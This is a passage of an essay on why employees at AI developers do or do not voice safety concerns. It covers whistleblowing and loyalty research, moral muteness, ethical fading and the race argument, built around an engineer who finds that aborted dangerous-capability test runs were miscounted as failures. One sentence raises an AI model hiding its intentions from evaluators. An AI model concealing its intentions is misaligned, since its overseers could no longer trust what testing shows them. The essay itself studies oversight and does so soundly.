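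van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) take this further and argue that whistleblowers also choose between different loyalties. They suggest that companies could lower the psychological barriers to reporting by drawing attention to the larger groups that employees belong to. The engineer is loyal to her manager, her team and her company, but also to the people who will live with the technology. The missions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all name humanity as the beneficiary, so she can appeal to the mission itself when she questions the safety test.

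### Serving the public and protecting the agency

A 2010 government survey of US federal employees makes it possible to separate commitment to a public purpose from the wish to protect an organization. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed answers from 42,020 employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the year before the survey. It compared 1,764 who had reported the activity to someone able to act with 1,312 who had not reported it at all.

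The study measured loyalty by asking how much worries such as harming the agency's reputation or appearing disloyal would affect a decision to report. It measured concern for others with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me." Each extra point of concern for others on a 5-point scale was associated with 1.32 times the odds of reporting, and each extra point of loyalty on a 4-point scale with 0.88 times the odds. About 57 percent of the people in this comparison had reported what they saw. From that average, one more point of concern for others corresponds to a 64 percent chance of reporting, and one more point of loyalty to a 54 percent chance.

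The questions about concern for others included one about making "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency." Answers to it correlated more strongly with answers about public service than with worries about loyalty. So an employee can be devoted to her organization without being especially anxious to protect its reputation, and it was this anxiety that was associated with silence.

Employees filled in the survey after making their decisions, so those who had kept quiet may have mentioned loyalty to justify their silence. Dungan and colleagues therefore asked 150 online workers about their values before asking whether they would report wrongdoing, and found the same pattern. This rules out justification after the fact, but only for what people said they would do. Among federal employees, the loyalty result was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted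 for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, but the result for concern for others held up.

Most of the wrongdoing in the survey was waste, and only 4 percent involved a danger to public health or safety. Unlike many of the federal employees surveyed, the engineer also isn't sure anything is wrong. Employees who gave more weight to doubts about proof or seriousness were less likely to have reported wrongdoing, which fits the earlier evidence that people wait for solid data.

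### Why colleagues may resent an objector

An employee willing to object may still worry about how her colleagues will treat her. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, ran four experiments on how people judge someone who refuses on principle to do something they have done themselves. In the first, with 60 people, participants who had given a speech against their own views disliked a person who had refused to give one. People who had not been involved preferred the refuser to someone who had complied.

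In the other experiments, participants played detective and chose among three burglary suspects. The evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. Participants then read a form, supposedly from an earlier participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive. In a version with 117 men, those who had accused the Black suspect themselves liked a refuser less than someone who had complied, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The researchers attributed this to participants expecting the refuser to think badly of them. In the last experiment, participants who first wrote about a quality they valued in themselves did not show the same resentment.

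This evidence is weak. The second experiment had only 49 usable participants, and the difference in its main comparison could have been due to chance. Reinhart (2017), in *Resenting moral rebels*, describes an attempt to repeat the final experiment online with 75 people. They also liked the refuser less, but that difference could have been due to chance too. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, counts this attempt and one other as failures. Monin objected that the online version had replaced an eight-minute writing exercise with a short question. The objection is reasonable for the test of whether writing reduces resentment, but it does less to explain the weak result for resentment itself. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* finds flaws in both the original study and the repetition and concludes that the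 main idea still needs to be demonstrated.

*When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016), a study of real workplaces, suggests that resentment of people who object depends on their rank. The researchers asked 239 employees to recall unethical behavior by a coworker that they had let pass, then to rate the warmth of another colleague who had known about it. They randomly assigned each employee to rate a colleague who had objected or one who had not, and one of high or low rank.

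| Colleague | Warmth if the colleague kept quiet | Warmth if the colleague objected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low rank | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| High rank | 4.00 | 4.43 |

Wellman and colleagues attribute the difference to people expecting leaders to take a stand and junior employees to go along. Both differences were statistically significant, but the drop for low-ranking objectors was no longer significant when the researchers did not control for how well the two people had got on before. However, in two further experiments, participants who found an objector less warm were more inclined to punish him socially, for example with insults or pressure.

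If these results carry over to a launch review, the people most likely to resent the engineer are colleagues who read the same transcripts and approved the test anyway. They may resent her more at a company whose staff think of themselves as unusually careful, because her doubt threatens that self-image. A senior researcher could raise the same doubt at less personal risk, so the engineer might do better to find one who is willing to do so and share the transcripts before the meeting.

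### When committed members object

The psychologist Dominic Packer has argued that strong attachment to a group can lead to dissent. In his normative conflict model, some people break with a group's norms because they want to change them, and others because they have stopped caring about the group. The model predicts that strongly attached members will conform as long as they see nothing wrong with the norms but will object once they think the norms are harming the group. Weakly attached members have less reason to argue for the group's sake.

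*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies that support the model. In the first, strongly attached members recalled disagreements in their groups and described their own objections as meant to help the group. In two experiments, such members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. A 2009 paper by Packer reports that strongly attached members spoke up about collective problems, while weakly attached members stayed silent.

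*Loyal rebels* (2017) tested the model in the workplace by studying constructive deviance, in which employees break their organization's rules to help it or the people it serves. Employees who identified with their organization were more likely to do this only if they saw a conflict between its rules and some better standard. Quietly breaking a rule is different from objecting to it in a meeting, and an employee might break it to avoid having to object. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that identification simply makes people obedient.

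According to the model, the engineer's attachment to the company will lead her to speak up if she thinks relying on a broken test betrays the company's mission. But if her colleagues convince her that a delay would harm the mission more, for instance by helping less careful rivals, the same attachment gives her a reason to keep quiet. The model does not predict which view she will come to hold.

Her colleagues may also disagree with her about whether she is being loyal. Loustau and Young (2026), in *Redefining Loyalty*, surveyed 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in the 2024 US presidential election, 340 Republicans who supported Donald Trump, and 294 Democrats. The dissenting Republicans saw themselves as more loyal to their party than Trump's supporters thought they were. Trump's supporters also considered them less typical Republicans and more likely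 to defect. In all three groups, people who judged the dissenters to be loyal felt warmer toward them. Voting for the other party's candidate is far more serious than questioning a test, so the gap in perception may be smaller at work.

*Social Identity and Dissent*, a study of left- and right-leaning Israelis, suggests that the direction of dissent also matters. Participants who identified strongly with their side were more willing to depart from its norms when this took them further from the opposing side. Departures toward the opposing side drew harsher reactions, especially from strong identifiers. At an AI developer whose staff regard their rivals as reckless, a call for stricter tests could therefore sound like devotion to the company's values. An employee who asks for the same change by saying that a rival's tests are better might get a colder reception.

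### What makes a mission encourage dissent

Most of these findings are compatible, because the researchers studied different kinds of loyalty in different situations. A mission seems to encourage or discourage dissent depending on whether people see an objection as serving or betraying the mission, whether they trust the organization to treat the objection fairly, and whether the objector could cope with losing her place in the group.

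The evidence is strongest for the first condition. Packer's experiments and the survey of federal employees both link dissent to concern for a larger good. Objectors who think they are helping their group may also be right, since Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe experiments in which groups cooperated more when members could report wrongdoing.

Federal employees who thought their organization treated people fairly were somewhat more likely to have reported what they saw and, if they did, to have kept the report inside the agency. A 2008 study of nurses by Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam also linked silence to how strongly nurses identified with their group and how fair they thought its procedures were. The evidence for the third condition is more indirect and comes mainly from the zookeepers, whose reluctance to quit may have weakened their position.

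The engineer's calculation shows how the conditions can combine. Suppose the mission doubles her gain from preventing a dangerous launch, from 100 points to 200. The other numbers are again invented.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Colleagues see her doubt as serving the mission | 5% × 200 = 10 | 10% × 80 = 8 | She speaks |
| They see it as disloyal, so punishment is twice as likely | 5% × 200 = 10 | 20% × 80 = 16 | She is silent |
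| They see it as disloyal, but a fair review doubles the chance of change | 10% × 200 = 20 | 20% × 80 = 16 | She speaks |
| The review is fair, but losing her place would hurt twice as much | 10% × 200 = 20 | 20% × 160 = 32 | She is silent |

Her belief in the mission is equally strong in all four rows. Two companies with equally devoted employees could therefore receive very different numbers of warnings, so a company can't assume that devoted employees would tell it about a problem.

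### Who joins, and what else keeps them quiet

People who join a mission-driven company usually believe in its purpose already, and the company may have hired them partly for that reason. If its employees speak up more than those at an ordinary company, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the mission or the sort of people it attracts. Following the same people from before they joined would be a better test than comparing companies. A company could also randomly vary whether invitations to a launch review mention its mission, then count the concerns raised in each review.

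Self-selection could increase some kinds of dissent and reduce others. Employees who join because they believe in the mission have a strong reason to care whether a safety test works. But if nearly all of them accept the company's basic strategy, few will think of questioning it. Executives will then hear as little criticism of the strategy as they would if employees had objections and stayed silent.

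People who lose faith in the strategy may also leave. If 20 of 100 employees come to doubt it during a year, half of them quit, and the company replaces those 10 with believers, a survey at the end of the year would show 90 percent agreement and miss the doubters who left.

Owning shares can also discourage or encourage dissent. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares, some of which an employee gives up if she leaves before a certain date. If the engineer would lose $300,000 in shares by losing her job, a 10 percent chance of dismissal costs her $30,000 on average. Everyone else at the review who owns shares also has a reason to dislike a delay that might lower their value. But a serious accident could lower it much more, so shareholders have some reason to want to hear about a broken test. They have this incentive only to the extent that the company would be harmed, and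 that harm may be small compared with the harm to the public. Once the engineer can sell her shares, she may even find it easier to object, because she can afford to be out of work.

The effect of friendship may be harder to estimate. In the first study by Waytz and colleagues, with 83 people, the average willingness to report an offense fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 4.48 for a close friend. That study asked about reporting misconduct, while the engineer would only be pointing out a possible mistake. But if a close friend wrote the test software, she would be criticizing his work in front of the people who decide on his promotion. She could instead ask him privately to look at the transcripts before the review. This would be a quick check, and quick checks make even weak warnings worth investigating. If he finds a fault, he can report it himself. If he tells her to leave it alone and she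 still has doubts, speaking at the review will also mean going against her friend.

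## Studies of moral language at work

If the engineer speaks up at the launch review, she still has to choose her words. "Many of the runs ended early" and "we could be putting people at risk" may describe the same problem, but the first sounds like routine engineering and the second like an accusation. Researchers have suggested that moral language is rare at work because people keep their moral concerns to themselves, or because they stop noticing that a decision has a moral side.

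### Moral muteness

In the 1980s, Frederick Bird and James Waters interviewed managers about the moral questions in their work. They found that many managers avoided moral terms even when acting for moral reasons, and called this moral muteness. They write that such managers present their choices as "guided exclusively by organizational interests, practicality and economic good sense" (quoted in Molthan-Hill, *The moral muteness of managers: An Anglo-American phenomenon?*). For example, a manager who thinks it would be wrong to mislead a customer might tell colleagues only that the company can't afford to lose the account.

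Bird and Waters (1989), in *The Moral Muteness of Managers*, argue that managers avoid moral talk because they think it threatens harmony, effectiveness and their image of power. A moral objection can sound like blame and start a quarrel. People can argue about right and wrong for a long time without deciding anything, and someone who talks about duty may look idealistic or weak. An engineer at a frontier AI developer could have all of these worries about speaking up in a meeting where people want to settle a launch date.

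The managers did recognize moral problems. In an earlier paper on such interviews, Waters and Bird (1987) report that almost half of the cases managers described involved behavior they considered immoral, ambiguous or uncertain. They could discuss these cases with a researcher, but the interviews rely on their own accounts, so it is harder to know what they said in their meetings.

Muteness also seems to vary between countries. Between 2002 and 2004, Molthan-Hill interviewed 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy about environmental issues, usually for two to three hours each. The British managers stressed that they were morally neutral, while the German managers tended to use moral arguments and often gave them more weight than financial ones. The sample is small, and most companies supplied only one manager, but the contrast suggests that muteness is a habit of some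 business cultures and not a necessary part of managing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all developed in the United States or Britain, where researchers have found muteness among managers.

Managers can be reluctant to use moral language at work even in companies with a moral purpose. Molthan-Hill describes a 2000 study by Crane that included "social mission companies," which put social goals ahead of economic ones. Their senior managers spoke at length about their own moral values but were reluctant to bring this language into other levels of the organization. If the same is true at AI developers, an engineer could hear her chief executive talk about humanity's future in an interview but never hear the subject raised at a launch review.

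### Ethical fading

Morally mute people know what they are leaving out, but Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argue in *Ethical Fading* that people can also hide the moral side of a decision from themselves. They then decide on other grounds, such as cost or schedule, and still think of themselves as ethical. Tenbrunsel and Messick name four factors that contribute to this: euphemisms, gradual change, mistakes about who or what caused a harm, and people's limited view of themselves.

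Euphemisms work by describing a procedure instead of what happens to people. If a launch team records aborted test runs as a "known limitation," the phrase is accurate, but nobody reading it has a reason to think about a cyberattack.

People accept gradual change because they compare each decision with the last one. Suppose a team approves a launch although 5 percent of its test runs ended early, and each later launch team accepts 1.5 times the previous share. After five more launches, the accepted share is 38 percent. Nobody would have agreed to go from 5 to 38 percent in one step. Vaughan's account of NASA engineers who came to accept damaged O-rings describes much the same process.

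The engineer's manager might mistake the cause of any harm and blame it on the criminal who misused the model, or on the team that wrote the software. He might also lack the self-knowledge to see that he, too, wants the launch to go ahead and that this biases how he reads the evidence.

The 2004 paper is mainly theoretical. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) reviews evidence that self-deception is possible, including a study in which people's beliefs about whether a recorded voice was their own depended on how they felt about themselves at the time. This evidence does not show that euphemisms change what a launch team notices.

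Muteness and fading can look the same in a meeting and in its minutes. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask attendees privately what had worried them. A mute engineer would say that someone might get hurt, while an engineer subject to fading would truthfully say that she was worried about the schedule. A promise that nobody will suffer for raising moral concerns could therefore help the mute engineer but not her colleague, who has none to raise. A standing agenda question, such as "who could this harm?", might help both.

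Moral muteness may also lead people to lose sight of the concerns they leave unspoken. Bird and Waters list "amnesia about ethical dimensions of business practice" among the long-term harms of muteness, along with stress and the neglect of abuses. Someone who has long expressed her moral concerns in business terms may forget that she is translating, and a newcomer who hears only the business terms may never learn about the moral concerns behind them.

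Fading also makes people unreliable when they report their own conduct. According to the University of Notre Dame, where Tenbrunsel worked, she sees the process in three phases: people predict that they will behave ethically, fail to do so, and then remember having done so. Surveys that ask employees whether they ignored a moral problem will miss those who never saw the problem as a moral one.

### How a weak penalty reduced cooperation

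The best-known experiments on this subject varied a penalty rather than the wording. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (1999), participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution, and decided how closely to follow the agreement. Some faced a modest fine for breaking it and others faced none.

In two studies, people who faced a weak fine for cheating cooperated less than people who faced no fine, although economists would expect a fine to make cheating less attractive. The second study suggested that this happened because participants tended to see a business decision when there was a fine, and an ethical decision about whether to keep their word when there was none.

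A fine can encourage cheating if it is large enough to make people calculate but too small to make cheating unprofitable. In an invented example, breaking an agreement saves a company 100 points, inspectors catch one violation in ten, and the fine is 200 points. The expected fine is 20 points, so a manager who does the sum will cheat. A manager who faces no fine would gain even more by cheating, but she may never do the sum, because she thinks the question is whether to keep a promise. A fine of more than 1,000 points would deter both managers by making cheating unprofitable.

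A third study supported a two-step explanation in which the penalty influences what kind of decision people think they are making, which then influences how much the size of the penalty matters to them. In *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, Weber, Kopelman and Messick give a more general account, in which people facing a choice ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" If they are right, anything that changes how people understand the situation, such as the name of a meeting, could change what they do.

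Field evidence supports this. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for collecting children late, more parents came late. But penalties don't always weaken moral motivation. In conservation experiments published in 2016, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate, and disapproved more of others who failed to, when there were formal sanctions. Other researchers have found that the effect depends on whether the sanction is financial or social. People can apparently treat a penalty either as a sign that breaking a rule is wrong or as a fee for breaking it.

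The original participants were playing a role, and their cheating did no real harm. *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, a newspaper article that Tenbrunsel co-wrote, presents the result as an example of ethical fading. The result does show that people can lose sight of a moral question quite easily, but it is only indirect evidence about euphemisms because the researchers varied the fine, not the wording.

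The finding matters to any company that polices its own conduct. Chui and Grieder cite a 2018 survey in which 54 percent of employees worldwide said that their organization had an internal system for investigating and disciplining ethical violations. If an AI developer took 1 percent off a team's bonus for each skipped safety check, busy teams might accept the deduction and keep skipping checks.

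### The vocabulary of AI developers

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned in the fall of 2026 and criticized both the practice and the name. He wrote that OpenAI has thrived by "trial and error (which it calls 'iterative deployment')," a method that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026).

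"Iterative deployment" and "trial and error" both describe a cycle of release and repair, but only Robinson's term, "trial and error", mentions error. "Deployment" describes what the company does and leaves out the people affected when it goes wrong. But "iterative" conveys, as "trial and error" does not, that a company can release systems in small steps and learn from problems while they are still minor. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Whether "iterative deployment" is a euphemism depends largely on whether the failures stay small enough to correct. Robinson pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that they don't.

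In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the former staffer described his colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices," and said that he and they were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. This resembles fading more than muteness, because nobody in his account is hiding a moral conviction. But lack of time could explain it even if vocabulary played no part, and one former employee can't establish how a whole company thinks.

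"Shipping," the software industry's usual word for releasing a product, raises a similar problem. If the question at the review is "can we ship on Thursday?", the engineer's doubt about the test becomes a doubt about the date. Asking "is this safe enough to give to the public?" would lead to a different discussion. "Shipping" is so common that using it is no sign of bad faith, and an engineer can say it while thinking hard about safety.

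OpenAI's mission of benefiting "all of humanity" is openly moral, but it specifies only an end. Molthan-Hill cites an argument by Roberts that managers tend to justify themselves morally by their ends alone, with the survival and growth of the organization as a "blanket justification" for all sorts of practices. Managers could use the benefit of humanity to justify even more. Critics can also appeal to the mission, as a standard the company has already accepted. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that the company was "shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of all of humanity" but that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*).

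### The case for technical language

Technical wording can also make people take a risk more seriously, because they know what to look for and what to do. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, defines its Critical level by particular abilities, which gave the company a definite reason to restrict its work with Astra. Under a purely moral rule, staff would have had to argue about how much danger was too much, with no agreed way to settle it.

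This works only for risks that someone can measure. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse." A team that discusses only what it can measure may spend an hour on a cyberattack score and no time on whether the model hides its intentions. Exact wording also leaves room for evasion, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI's July models were Critical.

AI developers also discuss catastrophe in public, so it would be wrong to call them morally mute. Constantin notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, that OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed the plan, and that staff at several leading developers have warned of catastrophic risks. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of Robinson's essay by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that Paul Christiano warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control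 in the very near future. Christiano wrote this as he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee.

Speaking about extinction in general is easier than telling a colleague that his test may be endangering people. Crane's senior managers were also comfortable with moral language, except when using it with people lower in the organization. Executives' public statements can't show how people talk at launch reviews, where an objection would delay a launch.

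### One objection in three wordings

Suppose the engineer has now counted the runs. Out of 100, the model succeeded at the attack in 6, failed in 54, and ended early in 40, which the software recorded as failures. The team's limit is 20 percent. She could put her objection in any of these ways:

- **Moral:** "We'd be telling the public that we know this model won't help someone attack a hospital. We don't know that, and they're the ones who would get hurt."
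- **Technical:** "Forty runs ended early and we counted them all as failures. We can't say the model is under the limit until we rerun them."
- **Commercial:** "If the score is wrong and someone uses the model in an attack, we'll face lawsuits and may have to withdraw it. A week's delay is cheaper."

Her colleagues can check the technical version. The reported success rate is 6 percent, but the true rate is 46 percent if every aborted run would have succeeded, so the test can't show whether the model is above or below the limit. She accuses nobody and needs no theory of right and wrong. However, she has not said why the limit matters, and her manager could deal with her objection by listing the aborted runs as a known limitation or by raising the limit to 50 percent.

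The commercial version of her objection is relevant to people responsible for the budget, but it commits her to the result of the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cost the company $200 million, and a week's delay costs $5 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so her own argument favors launching. If the attack would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $20 million, four times the cost of the delay. She objected because of that harm, but she didn't mention it.

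Only the moral version mentions the people at risk and the company's honesty toward them. It is also the most likely to offend whoever approved the test, and without details it gives executives nothing to act on. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He may have had good reasons to omit the details, but readers couldn't tell from that sentence which decision Anthropic should have made differently.

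The engineer doesn't have to choose just one. She could say, "Forty runs ended early, so we don't know whether this model would help someone attack a hospital, and we're about to tell people that we do." Her colleagues can check the number, and if someone proposes raising the limit, they will know what they would be accepting.

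## The argument that slowing down lets worse actors win

Suppose the engineer reports at the review that forty test runs ended early, and an executive answers, "You may be right, but if we keep delaying, a less careful company will get there first." This race argument implies that delay is also a safety risk, so an employee who cares about safety can't easily dismiss it.

### Why careful developers build frontier models

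Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. A cautious company that stays far behind the frontier can't do this work. Anthropic admitted that its research might also speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released a version only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

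In another passage, which the forum user kouteiheika quotes, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet." If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

OpenAI made a similar case in its 2018 charter, writing that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." It also warned of a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would have kept two careful developers from racing each other, though OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival qualified. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI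 has since dropped the promise.

People also make this argument about countries. Anthropic writes in a paper on the United States and China that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape its rules and norms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that refusing to build AI either withholds its benefits from people or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments, though he also considers building too quickly reckless.

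A leading company may also be able to improve its rivals' practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

The strongest version of the argument is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not one careful company stops. If it stopped, the company would lose its research and its influence on rules and competitors, and the public would be no safer.

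### How a race makes everyone less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

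The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0 the team doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead, both teams know it, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20 percent chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the second team has less reason to gamble, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

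The model gives the race argument some support, since a team with a larger lead can be more careful. But each team in it cuts safety because the others might, not because it is reckless by nature, and more teams or more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. In the national version of the argument, enmity is high, meaning that a rival's victory would be terrible even if its AI worked as intended.

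Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Their model leaves out regulators and agreements between teams, and it assumes that safety always slows teams down. It can show how a race might work, but it can't be used to estimate the risk from a real one.

### What a pause costs and what a week costs

In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful developer leads and 20 percent if a rival does. A long pause would cut the careful developer's chance of leading from 60 to 40 percent. If the pause changed nothing else, it would raise the overall risk from 14 to 16 percent, so the race argument would work in this case.

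| Choice | Chance that the careful developer leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep going | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Pause | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Keep going, if racing adds 3 points to both risks | 60% | 13% | 23% | 17% |

In the first two rows, pausing makes a catastrophe more likely. But if racing itself adds 3 points of risk, for example because everyone has less time for testing, continuing is worse than pausing. Pausing reduces the lead by 20 points, and each lost point adds a tenth of a point of risk, so pausing adds 2 points of risk. The argument succeeds only if racing adds less than that.

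A defender could reply that a lone pause wouldn't end the race. If rivals kept competing and half of the extra 3 points remained, the risk after a pause would be 17.5 percent, slightly worse than continuing. A slowdown by all developers at once could remove all 3 points without changing who leads and bring the risk back to 14 percent. Similarly, a 2023 post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, predicts that a well-enforced global pause would reduce risk significantly but calls the effects of a pause in the West alone more ambiguous.

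The result also depends on how much more careful the company is than its rivals. If the risk with a rival in the lead were 12 percent instead of 20, the pause would raise the risk by only 0.4 percentage points. Companies have an incentive to overestimate this difference, and two developers that each consider the other reckless will both conclude that they have to race.

The engineer, however, is asking for only a week's delay. Suppose that would lower the company's chance of leading from 60 to 59 percent, adding 0.1 points of risk. If fixing the test removes 0.5 points, the delay lowers overall risk by 0.4 points. The race argument would justify overriding her only if the delay lowered the company's chance of leading by more than 5 points.

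The 0.5-point estimate should already account for the chance that she is wrong. If the fix would remove 0.5 points only if the fault is real, and the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected gain is 0.05 points and the delay isn't worth it. The race argument can therefore be a good reason to reject a weak warning, but it is hardly a reason to refuse a colleague one evening to check it. Executives are right to count small delays, since twenty like hers would lose as much lead as the pause, but they should also count what each delay prevents.

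### How the argument can discourage objections

Even when the race argument doesn't justify overriding an objection, it can make people less willing to raise one. The engineer thinks of herself as protecting the public, but if the executive says that delay helps a reckless rival, her colleagues may see her as endangering the public. That makes them more likely to punish her socially. The argument may also reduce how much she values stopping the launch. In her original calculation, stopping it was worth 100 points to her. If she comes to believe that a week's delay would do 60 points of harm by helping the rival, stopping it is worth only 40.

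The engineer can rerun her test, but she can't check the claim about the rival. She doesn't know how far ahead it is, how careful it is, or whether a week's delay would matter. Her executives may not know much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, states that the company often won't have enough information to tell which competitive situation it is in. If the engineer has to prove that a delay won't help a rival, she needs evidence that no one at the review could provide.

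The executive can also give this answer to any objection, regardless of its merit or the length of the delay it would cause. An employee who hears it at every review may conclude that no safety concern will ever be important enough to justify a delay, and stop raising concerns out of resignation, even if nobody has threatened her.

A company could reduce these effects by asking anyone who uses the race argument to estimate how much lead the company would lose by delaying and how much that matters. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for its published risk reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers pose anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report. The rule doesn't cover what an executive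 says at an ordinary launch review.

### Do employees keep quiet or agree?

The best evidence that the race argument influences employees comes from what they say. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first," and Samuel Marks, who still works there, cited fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Both were explaining why companies continue, and neither described an employee who held back a particular concern because of the argument.

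Employees may instead have found the argument convincing. In *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, an Anthropic researcher writes that the company's safety research largely depends on keeping up with the most advanced AI. People who believe this have good reason to join a frontier developer, and they are not withholding an objection to its strategy.

Some employees also accept that there is a race but think something can be done about it. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition discourages any one company from slowing down and asks the US government to support tools for slowing down together. These employees spoke up about the industry's pace despite the race argument, though signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is safer than objecting alone to a launch.

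Agreement probably explains much of the lack of opposition to the companies' basic strategy. It explains silence about a broken test less well, because someone who fully accepts the race argument still has reason to support a delay that removes more risk than it adds. A company that ran the planted-fault trial described earlier could test whether the argument also suppresses objections it doesn't refute, by having an executive mention a rival's progress in a random half of the launch reviews. If employees reported fewer faults in those reviews, that would indicate that it does. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin so far.

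### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote the race argument into version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

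Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

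The new policy still requires delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not require delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation the race argument is mostly about. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

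The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the change on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. An Anthropic researcher had titled a 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*.

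Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new version, replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what. In his post on the policy (2026), he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies. Both accounts can be true, since the people who shape a policy may see it as a draft while their colleagues describe it as a promise.

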